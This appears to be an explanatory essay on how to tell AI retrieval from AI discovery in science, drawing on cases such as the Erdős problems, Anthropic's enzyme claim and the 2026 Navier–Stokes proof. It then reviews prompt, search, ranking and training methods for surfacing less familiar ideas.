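Suppose a search would find 80% of earlier sources, and it finds nothing. If an obscure question had a 50% chance of having been answered before, the chance that an earlier answer exists is now 17%. For a famous problem, where that chance was only 1%, it is now 0.2%. The search would have to find 99% of earlier sources to bring the obscure question down to 1%.

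### Ten Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,179 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University noticed that number 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a solution. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

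Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published work he had missed. The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

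The claim that GPT-5 "found solutions" could mean either that it worked them out or that it looked them up. It had retrieved published results, and more exact wording would probably have prevented people from mistaking them for new discoveries. The search was still useful to mathematicians because the papers were scattered and used inconsistent terms.

If an evaluator gave a point for every problem on a list that moved from "open" to "solved", a system could score highly by finding old papers. The risk is especially large for minor Erdős problems. Solutions to them are rarely worth submitting to a journal, and other mathematicians rarely cite them, so there is a fair chance that an unnoticed answer exists. Some authors did not know they had solved an Erdős problem. Google's Gemini found that a passing remark in a 1981 paper settled problem 1089.

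By February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved. Howlett describes most of this help as literature search. In many other cases, models combined existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model wrote an original and valid proof with little human input. Because the total combines these three outcomes, it is a poor measure of how often models make discoveries. An evaluator can still use these problems by checking every solution for prior art and reporting the three outcomes separately.

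Another option is to use problems whose solutions are unpublished. Eleven mathematicians tried this in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten problems whose solutions they had not yet published. They first tested the problems on language models to make sure that the answers were not in the training data. Soon after the launch, a partial proof of one problem turned up on an archived copy of Martin Hairer's personal website. Hairer had contributed the problem but overlooked the archived proof. Asking a finding's author whether it has been published is therefore not always enough.

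### A hypothesis and the paper behind it

The answer that Google's AI co-scientist gave José Penadés was not in any single source, so his case is harder to classify. His team studies pieces of DNA that move between bacteria, and wanted to know how one family of them had reached so many species. These elements travel in a protein shell and need a tail to enter a new cell, which they take from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The team's unpublished answer was that the elements can also pick up loose tails outside the cell, so they can use tails from different phages to enter different species.

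New Scientist later reported that the researchers had given the system their own 2023 paper, which described how these elements take tails from phages. When they wrote it, they believed an element could take a tail only from a phage infecting the same cell. The system therefore had most of the answer in its input and needed only to drop this assumption.

Penadés himself said that the system put together published pieces, so this is a combination. The comparison between the system's two days and the team's years also looks less impressive, because the team spent much of that time on experiments that showed the answer was correct, while the system produced a hypothesis with help from a paper by the same scientists.

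Dropping the restriction is still some evidence that the system did more than retrieve, because a system that only repeated its sources would have returned the narrower idea in the 2023 paper. New Scientist suggested a less flattering possibility, that the system succeeded because it overlooked the apparent limitation that had held the researchers back. An evaluator could check whether the system's reasoning mentions the restriction and gives a reason to reject it, or state the restriction prominently in the input and see whether the system still proposes the hypothesis.

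The user's documents are part of the test, so an evaluator should measure what they contribute. In this case, that would mean asking the question three times, with no attachment, with the 2023 paper, and with a version of the paper that leaves out the finding about tails. If only the full paper leads to the right hypothesis, most of the credit belongs to whoever chose the attachment. But the model may also have learned the paper in training, so the evaluator would need to audit the model's recall of it before drawing any conclusion from the run with no attachment.

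The check also covers only one hypothesis at a time. Another of the system's suggestions, which was new to the team, could be more original than the hypothesis that made the news, or it could already be in a paper the team has not read.

### An enzyme system that another team knew

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running its Claude model had found a new enzyme system in phage DNA. The system is based on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA are next to the enzyme's gene. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

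Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. It acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and claims only that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene. Anthropic did not know what the system does.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that Anthropic's team gave the agents a short brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems among 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, collected about 200,000 enzyme clusters and filed 19 reports. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, one agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The agent then worked out how many repeats there were, checked whether they matched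 any known system, and looked for earlier papers about them. Only after that did it write up the find.

This literature search was a rough prior-art check, but it could not find unpublished work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes since 2022. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) summarises his account from The New York Times. His team nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" after the unusually large "jumbo" phages that carry them, and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had also shared unpublished information with Claude, which it used to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

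Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The company's descriptions of the human role vary a little. Its announcement described the scientists' involvement as limited to the initial prompt and the laboratory work, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". According to the technical report, its authors directed the analysis after the initial search.

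The match could have come about in several ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent found the repeats independently in the DNA | It stops reporting an array when the evaluator replaces the repeats with random DNA |
| The model learned about them from Mestre's conversations | It can describe the repeats without seeing the DNA, or it knows the nickname |
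| People steered the search | Prompts or messages from the first phase mention repeats or jumbo phages |

The public evidence gives some support to independent discovery. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), Anthropic's scientists report that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They also traced this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that Claude could see the pattern in the DNA, but weaker evidence about why it was looking there, since a model that had learned about these enzymes might have been more inclined to examine them.

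The match alone is weak evidence of copying, because both teams were studying the same natural object. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 5% probability that the conversations influenced the model. Suppose also that a match was certain if they did, and that a thorough search of the same DNA would have found the repeats half the time if they did not. The match then raises the probability of influence to only about 10%. A matching detail that is not in the DNA would be much stronger evidence. If the agent had called the enzymes "jumbotrons", and this was 200 times as likely with influence as without it, the probability would rise from 5% to 91%.

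The repeats were new to the published literature, and the agent found them in raw data rather than by combining papers. However, Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that many people in the field already knew about these systems. A prior-art check should report both whether a finding had been published and whether specialists already knew about it.

Mestre's unpublished finding would have made an excellent held-out test answer if his team had not discussed it with Claude. Penadés's team had used its own unpublished result this way. Scientists planning such a test should keep the answer out of any tool made by the company whose model they will evaluate. Even if the company does not train on conversations, outsiders cannot easily confirm this, and that doubt alone can make the test result unconvincing.

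Some biologists thought the argument about priority missed the main issue. In a widely circulated criticism, Lucas Harrington wrote that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, adds that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring is still legitimate scientific work. On this view, the agents had produced a promising lead, as Swanson did with fish oil before anyone ran a trial.

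### Proofs of famous open problems

Several results from 2026 are much harder to explain as recall. Howlett wrote in February that AI was nowhere near solving major open problems in mathematics, but in September an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down, with its velocity growing without limit in a finite time. The system proved that it can when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents reached the result in 88 hours, and that OpenAI released both a written proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

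A computer check in Lean shows that a proof is correct but not that it is new, because Lean would also accept a copied proof. The evidence for novelty is the problem's fame. A correct solution was worth a million dollars, so it is very unlikely that one had gone unnoticed in a journal. In the formula for a failed search, e is therefore close to zero, whereas it can be substantial for a minor Erdős problem.

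Fame helps less with unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying fluid breakdown privately for about a year with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models. Buckmaster said they obtained key results on two related sets of equations on August 15. OpenAI said it started its own effort on September 1, after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved.

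Buckmaster suspected OpenAI might have trained on their private logs. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the company denied any ties to other research. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI розв'язала задачу на мільйон і потрапила в гучний науковий скандал* (2026), OpenAI said its developers and agents had no direct access to user data, but it could not completely rule out the use of anonymised data from its products.

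The rumour should be listed as part of what the system received. A team that hears a problem has been solved knows that an attempt is worth the computing time, and may guess which approach worked. But a rumour does not contain a proof, and even a leak of the private work would have left much to do, since the August results were about other equations. The private work also relied heavily on AI. By Buckmaster's account, Lean verified the pair's first AI-generated proof on August 22. The dispute therefore matters a great deal for credit but much less for whether AI systems can produce new mathematics, since they do so in both accounts.

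The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is an even better test of retrieval bias. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero, so a cleverer method could shrink the exponent only by a constant factor. OpenAI's AI found a method that takes 2^(o(n)) steps, whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, described the result and its machine-checked Lean proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

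Many papers had assumed the hypothesis in order to show that other problems are hard, so it would have appeared in the training data far more often as a working assumption than as a likely error. A system that only ranked familiar claims above unfamiliar ones would have put "the hypothesis is true" first. The systems may still have had a retrieval bias, starting with a strong preference for the accepted view and overcoming it through a long search for a method and a proof.

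It is less clear whether these proofs combined the literature or went beyond it. In one sense all of mathematics is combination, because every theorem follows from axioms already in print. A more practical test is whether specialists with the same papers would have found the missing steps routine, and they clearly did not for problems that had resisted experts for decades.

### Sutton's argument about generative AI

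Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that generative AI trained by supervised learning cannot make novel discoveries. A model trained this way learns to reproduce examples, such as the next word in a text. A reinforcement learning system instead tries things and learns from the rewards that follow.

In Sutton's view, creativity requires producing new things, evaluating them and keeping the best. A model that imitates examples can produce new combinations, but it has no goal to test them against. It may therefore write down a valuable idea and lose it because it doesn't recognise the idea's value.

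Sutton does not apply this conclusion to all AI. According to The Decoder, he accepts that the necessary feedback can come from a clear goal, such as a checkmate, a program that runs or a formally valid proof. He considers some systems with this kind of feedback "capable of true creativity and true discovery". His examples include AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs, and the programming agent Claude Code.

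The proofs of 2026 are consistent with Sutton's view, because the systems behind them worked on problems where a computer can check a proposed solution, and that is where he expects discovery. The proofs do refute the broader claim that systems built on language models can only repeat what they have read. To refute Sutton, a model trained only to imitate text would have to produce and recognise an important new result with no outside check.

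It is harder to say where the evaluation has to come from. OpenAI's system spent 88 hours on the main search for the Navier–Stokes proof, and the formal check in Lean took another 17 hours afterwards. During the search, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and presumably rejected many bad arguments by their own judgement. If a model can acquire that judgement by imitating text, which includes plenty of criticism and correction, supervised learning can supply some of the evaluation that Sutton says it lacks. He could reply that the judgement came from later training with rewards. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same problems and the same number of attempts before and after its reinforcement learning.

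People also disagree about who does the evaluating. When Sawhney or Penadés reads a model's output and recognises a good idea, the person and the model have together generated, evaluated and kept it. Sutton's argument then implies that the model did not make the discovery alone, but the scientist still has a new idea. For someone choosing a research assistant, getting that idea may matter more than who deserves the credit.

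The argument is most persuasive where ideas are slow to check. No program can confirm that the algal extract works, and a trial would take months. The agent that noticed the DNA repeats could count them and search for earlier reports, but it could not find out what the system does, which Harrington thought was the important part. An assistant in these fields often has to evaluate ideas by comparing them with the literature, and that comparison favours documented findings. A proof checker doesn't have this bias, because it applies the same rules to famous and new theorems.

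## Changing a system so that it surfaces less familiar ideas

In fields without a proof checker, a developer can still change how an assistant produces its list by altering the prompt, the search, the ranking or the model's training. Any of these changes can fill the list with unfamiliar ideas that are wrong, so an evaluator should measure both novelty and validity after each one. Experiments so far have mostly measured novelty.

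### Prompts

Asking the model for a bolder idea is the simplest change, but it may not do much. In *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?*, Aguilar Martín (2026) gave GPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 150 computer science papers and asked it to propose the paper that should come next. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the proposals scored an average of 0.149 higher against their source papers than the papers that later cited those sources. When he asked for a paper "written about three years from now", the gap was still 0.135. Proposals from GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, were even closer to their sources, though on a different set of papers. Other changes to the prompt may not help much either, since retrieved papers and personas brought only small gains in the survey of 6,749 scientists.

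Showing the model its earlier ideas has a larger effect. A model that answers the same request in separate sessions has no record of its earlier suggestions. Aguilar Martín asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 50 video game ideas, each in a separate session, and 45 of them had names beginning with "Tidewright". He then included the titles of earlier ideas in each new prompt. The typical similarity between two ideas fell from as high as 0.86 to between 0.50 and 0.53, compared with 0.40 for random real games.

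Language-model judges also rated ideas from plain requests with this memory as more novel than ideas from a more elaborate method that maps existing games, papers or patents by meaning, picks an empty spot on the map, and has a model write an idea that belongs there. This held for every version of the map method and all three kinds of item. The lead over one version ranged from about 1 to 5 points on a ten-point scale.

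The map method was meant to lead the model away from existing work, but it may have done badly because it gave the model existing work to imitate. The prompt described the empty spot using the eight existing items nearest to it, and the model received a score for how close each attempt came to the spot. When Aguilar Martín replaced those items with the neighbours of a different spot, the ideas moved towards the new neighbours.

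The judges' ratings are weak evidence of novelty. Aguilar Martín rated 80 ideas without knowing which method had produced them, and the correlation between his ratings and the judges' ranged from −0.32 to 0.36 across four batches. He also notes that the comparison does not show whether any of the ideas would work.

Memory makes ideas differ more from one another, but not necessarily from the literature. An assistant that must not repeat "fish oil" can move on to vitamin C and then zinc, which are also familiar. In the test with 150 papers, memory reduced the similarity among GPT-4o's proposals from 0.82 to 0.77, but the proposals were still 0.128 closer to the source than the later papers were. They also matched the closest later paper slightly less well (0.668, down from 0.680).

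### Search

Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, warn that heavy reliance on retrieved papers can keep a model's ideas close to well-covered topics. One solution is to treat similar papers as ideas to avoid. Wang, Downey and colleagues (2024), in *SCIMON*, built an early system that does this in a loop:

1. The model writes an idea for a given problem.
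2. A search finds the 20 most similar ideas in earlier papers.
3. The system shows the model those with a similarity of at least 0.6 and tells it to propose something significantly different.
4. The loop repeats until every earlier idea falls below 0.6.

Annotators compared the first and revised ideas for 70 problems in language processing. In the best version, which used GPT-4, 89% of the revised ideas were substantially different from the originals, but only 56% were more novel. The revisions often just added fashionable terms, as in "Dynamic Syntax-Aware Graph Fusion Networks". In a separate comparison without the loop, annotators rated the real paper's idea as clearly more novel and technical than GPT-4's in 85% of cases. These percentages are out of date, but the loop is still used as a baseline.

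Some of the improvement may come from revision alone, which Wang and colleagues did not test separately. Aguilar Martín tested it with GPT-5.4 mini. Two rounds of feedback about distance moved the model's proposals 0.061 further from the source paper, whereas two rounds of revision without feedback moved them 0.021. But the feedback did not clearly steer the proposals towards the papers that later cited the source, and the proposals' similarity to the closest of those papers fell by 0.021.

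A similarity threshold can also reject good ideas. "An algal extract that makes blood less viscous may ease Raynaud's disease" has almost the same wording as the fish-oil hypothesis, so the loop might discard it even though nobody has proposed the extract.

Another approach is to search for papers about problems with the same structure, even if their topics differ. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2026), in *TCA-SIR*, give the example of bone, which is strong and light because a hard shell surrounds an open lattice. An engineer could use the same principle in a bridge, although papers about bones and bridges share few words.

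In Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani's system, a language model receives a research problem and a candidate paper. It explains how the paper might help and states the principle that could transfer. A small added layer then scores the paper from 0 to 1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this on part of ResearchBench, the test that mixes two or three true inspirations with distractors in a list of 75 papers, and tested it on 240 other problems.

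| Method | MRR | True inspirations in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, asked for a transferable principle | 0.290 | 21.9% |
| Untrained model, asked to pick useful papers | 0.511 | 37.1% |
| Model trained only to score papers | 0.535 | 44.3% |
| TCA-SIR | 0.601 | 48.1% |

Asking an untrained model for a principle made the ranking much worse, so a developer cannot get this benefit by changing the prompt. It is less clear how much the written principles help after training. The model that only scored papers had about a quarter of TCA-SIR's gain in MRR over the direct request but about two thirds of its gain in the top three.

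The higher MRR does not show that the system finds less familiar ideas. The right answers are papers that contributed to already published hypotheses, and a system can score 1 by finding only the most obvious one. In two of the paper's main examples, the inspiration also comes from the same topic as the problem. One uses a paper about lithium–sulfur batteries to help with a lithium–sulfur battery, and the other uses a paper about a helium container for an X-ray satellite to help with a similar container for another X-ray satellite.

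The model may also have learned from training on ResearchBench which kinds of paper the benchmark labels as inspirations, much as search models learn which documents people tend to mark as relevant. Reporting results separately for inspirations from other disciplines would show whether the system finds distant ideas.

The method also takes a lot of computation. The model has to write a new passage for every pair of problem and paper, so searching a million papers would require a million passages per question. In practice, a faster search would have to narrow the field first, and it might discard the distant papers that the method is supposed to find.

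### Ranking

A developer can also keep the same candidates and change their order. One way is to subtract a penalty for familiarity:

score = merit − λ × familiarity

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is similar to subtracting the frequency term from a likelihood score, but it works with any estimate of merit.

In the hypothetical example below, merit is the assistant's estimate out of 10. Familiarity is the base-10 logarithm of the number of papers about the candidate's effects on blood, so it is 4 for fish oil and 0 for moss tea. The last four columns show each candidate's rank.

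| Candidate | Works? | Papers | Merit | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil | Yes | 10,000 | 9.0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Vitamin C | No | 1,000 | 7.2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Zinc | No | 1,000 | 6.1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Algal extract | Yes | 10 | 5.6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Moss tea | No | 1 | 3.5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Fern powder | No | 1 | 2.4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

With λ = 1, the two supplements that work are at the top. With λ = 2, the algal extract comes first, but two useless candidates follow it and fish oil drops to fifth. With λ = 3, moss tea comes first. False ideas rise because the penalty favours all obscure ideas, most of which are wrong.

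A penalty also can't correct a poor estimate of merit. If the assistant had given the algal extract a merit score of only 3.0, it would rank below moss tea at every value of λ, because moss tea would have both higher merit and lower familiarity.

Penalising popular topics can push down new ideas that researchers later pursue. Aguilar Martín listed all 1.3 million ways to combine three of 200 computer science topics. He then ranked the combinations that had never appeared in earlier papers, putting those with the most popular topics first. The ranking predicted which of them would appear in papers from 2023 to 2026 with an AUC of 0.95. This does not show that the popular combinations were better, because popular topics attract more attempts and publication does not prove merit. But a strong penalty on popular topics would have done badly on any test that uses later papers to judge which ideas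 were good.

The best value of λ probably differs between fields. In the same study, video games less similar to earlier ones received slightly better reviews, while patent applications less similar to earlier ones were slightly less likely to succeed. Both correlations were weak, at about 0.1.

A quota is easier to control than a penalty. Suppose the assistant fills the first three places by merit and reserves the next two for candidates with fewer than 100 papers. The list is then fish oil, vitamin C, zinc, the algal extract and moss tea. Useless obscure ideas can take at most two places, however many the system generates. Requiring a merit score of at least 5 for the reserved places would remove moss tea.

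Reserving tests for unfamiliar candidates loses fewer successes if the assistant chooses well among them. The earlier success rates were 60% for documented supplements, which have a favourable trial, and 2% for undocumented ones, which are suggested only by a chain of papers. A laboratory that tests ten documented supplements can expect six to work, none of them new. If it reserves four of the ten tests for undocumented candidates, it can expect 3.6 documented successes and 0.08 new ones. The quota is then justified only if finding a new treatment is worth at least 30 times as much to the laboratory as confirming a known one. If better screening raised the success rate of undocumented candidates to 20%, a new treatment would need to be worth only three times as much.

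### Training

Changing the prompt, search or ranking doesn't change the model's weights. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's capacity for discovery depends on the number of "monofacts" in its training data, meaning facts that appear there exactly once.

The argument starts from a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. Suppose a collection contains 20 reports about supplements: eight on fish oil, five on vitamin C, three on zinc, two on ginger, and one each on the algal extract and moss tea. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will cover a new supplement is the share of reports whose subject appears only once:

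2 / 20 = 10%

If we remove one of the 20 reports at random, the probability that its supplement is missing from the other 19 is 2/20, because only two reports have a supplement that appears in no other report.

The estimate needs a large sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on its error. With N reports, the estimate is within

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

of the true value with a probability of at least 1 − γ. For 10,000 reports and γ = 0.05, this is about 5 percentage points. For 20 reports it is over 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

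The missing mass is the total probability of the unseen cases. Kalai and Vempala had earlier considered a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often statements occur. Such a model must give unseen statements a total probability roughly equal to the missing mass. Kalai and Vempala assumed that almost all unseen statements are false, so their result linked monofacts to hallucination.

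Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that a discovery is also an unseen statement. They assume that existing evidence makes some unseen statements plausible, and call these the frontier. Let μ be the share of training statements that appear once, and suppose that each frontier statement has a probability between α and β of being true. Let ρ be the share of the model's unseen output that falls outside the frontier. For a well-calibrated model with plenty of data, the expected share of its output that consists of discoveries is then between

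α × (1 − ρ) × μ and β × μ

If μ is 10%, α is 0.2, β is 0.5 and ρ is 0.4, discoveries make up between 1.2% and 5% of the output. Under the same assumptions, if every frontier statement has a 20% chance of being true, the model produces four false frontier statements for each discovery. Because α and β are hard to estimate, the theory is more useful for predicting that discoveries rise with μ than for predicting their number.

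The researchers tested that prediction by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B. In the materials experiment, a model received a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a partial description of a crystal, and had to give its exact formula. The training materials came from a November 2024 database snapshot, and the test materials first appeared in a September 2025 snapshot. They varied the share of training examples whose set of elements appeared only once, while keeping the number of examples the same.

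As this share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of test materials that gpt-oss-20b identified within 16 attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8%. The model identified only 22.5% at the halfway point, so most of the gain came in the second half of the range. In the genomics experiment, the models had to find the single edit to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types. Success again rose with the share of monofacts for both models.

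A training set with more monofacts usually covers more sets of elements, and that variety could explain the result. To control for this, the researchers gave every training set 10,000 examples and 5,000 sets of elements. Discovery still rose with the share of monofacts, so the number of element sets can't be the full explanation. But at a share of 0%, every set of elements had two examples, while at 40%, 4,000 had one and the other 1,000 had six. The additional examples for those 1,000 could also have helped.

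When the model trained on its second-stage data three or five times instead of once, its calibration worsened most on the sets with many monofacts, and discovery no longer rose with the share of monofacts. This fits the theory, which subtracts calibration error from the lower bound.

The effect on validity depended on the test. On unseen materials from the same snapshot as the training data, a higher share of monofacts increased both discoveries and false answers. On the later materials, 98–99% of the model's answers were already absent from the training data, so with a higher share of monofacts the model gave correct answers in place of some false ones.

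These results suggest that a developer with a fixed budget should train on many subjects once instead of repeating a few. But the trivia experiments showed that models recall facts better when those facts appear often in training, so the same change could weaken an assistant's knowledge of documented findings. The experiments also used narrow tasks with exact answers, and nobody has shown that more monofacts would lead a research assistant to rank the algal extract higher.

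Another approach uses the dates of published findings. Chang, Ondov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries*, built ForeSCITE from about three million conclusions in biomedical abstracts published up to March 2023. An embedding model turns each conclusion into a list of 1,024 numbers, and the researchers grouped these lists into 407 topics. Within each topic, a simple classifier learned to separate early conclusions from recent ones, with an average accuracy of 85%. This gives a direction v in which the topic has been moving. To generate a hypothesis, ForeSCITE takes the numbers z for a published conclusion and calculates

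new point = z + α × v

where α here is the size of the step. A language model that the researchers trained to reconstruct conclusions from their numbers then turns the new point into text.

Chang and colleagues compared ForeSCITE with five baselines, starting from the same 236,057 recent conclusions. Three baselines used different prompts, one added retrieved papers, and one added a revision step adapted from SciMON. ForeSCITE produced a larger share of new pairs of biomedical terms than any of them, and more of its new pairs appeared in later papers. All five baselines used Llama 3 8B, so the comparison provides little evidence of how ForeSCITE would do against a current research assistant.

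At ForeSCITE's best settings, about 2% of all its pairs were new and appeared in the later papers. New pairs drawn at random appeared there only 0.00095% of the time. Simply favouring terms with many earlier connections raised this about 700-fold, to 0.689%, and ForeSCITE's rate was roughly three times that. The comparison slightly understates ForeSCITE's advantage, because its 2% is a share of all its pairs, including familiar ones, while the random baselines contain only new pairs. However, the random pairs could join unrelated topics, which makes them easier to beat.

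Larger steps produced more new pairs, but the share that later appeared in print was highest at intermediate steps. A familiarity penalty has the same trade-off, and a developer could choose α the same way, by tuning it on one set of held-out findings and testing it on another.

Expert review measures the loss of validity more directly. ForeSCITE wrote 1,465 hypotheses about CAR-T therapy, which uses modified immune cells to treat cancer. GPT-5 rated 240 of them as highly novel, and two cell biologists judged only 37 of those to be both new and biologically plausible. The results do not show how many of the other 203 were implausible and how many were already known. One hypothesis was that a particular type of CAR-T cell would work against synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, and a June 2026 study in mice supported it. But the researchers chose such examples after seeing the later literature,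 so the examples do not show how often the predictions come true.

ForeSCITE also extends the direction a field is already moving in, so it is better suited to finding the next step in an active area than to linking two groups of papers that have never cited each other. The algal extract case requires that kind of link. Chang and colleagues likewise expect agents that search and debate to be better at combining ideas from different fields.
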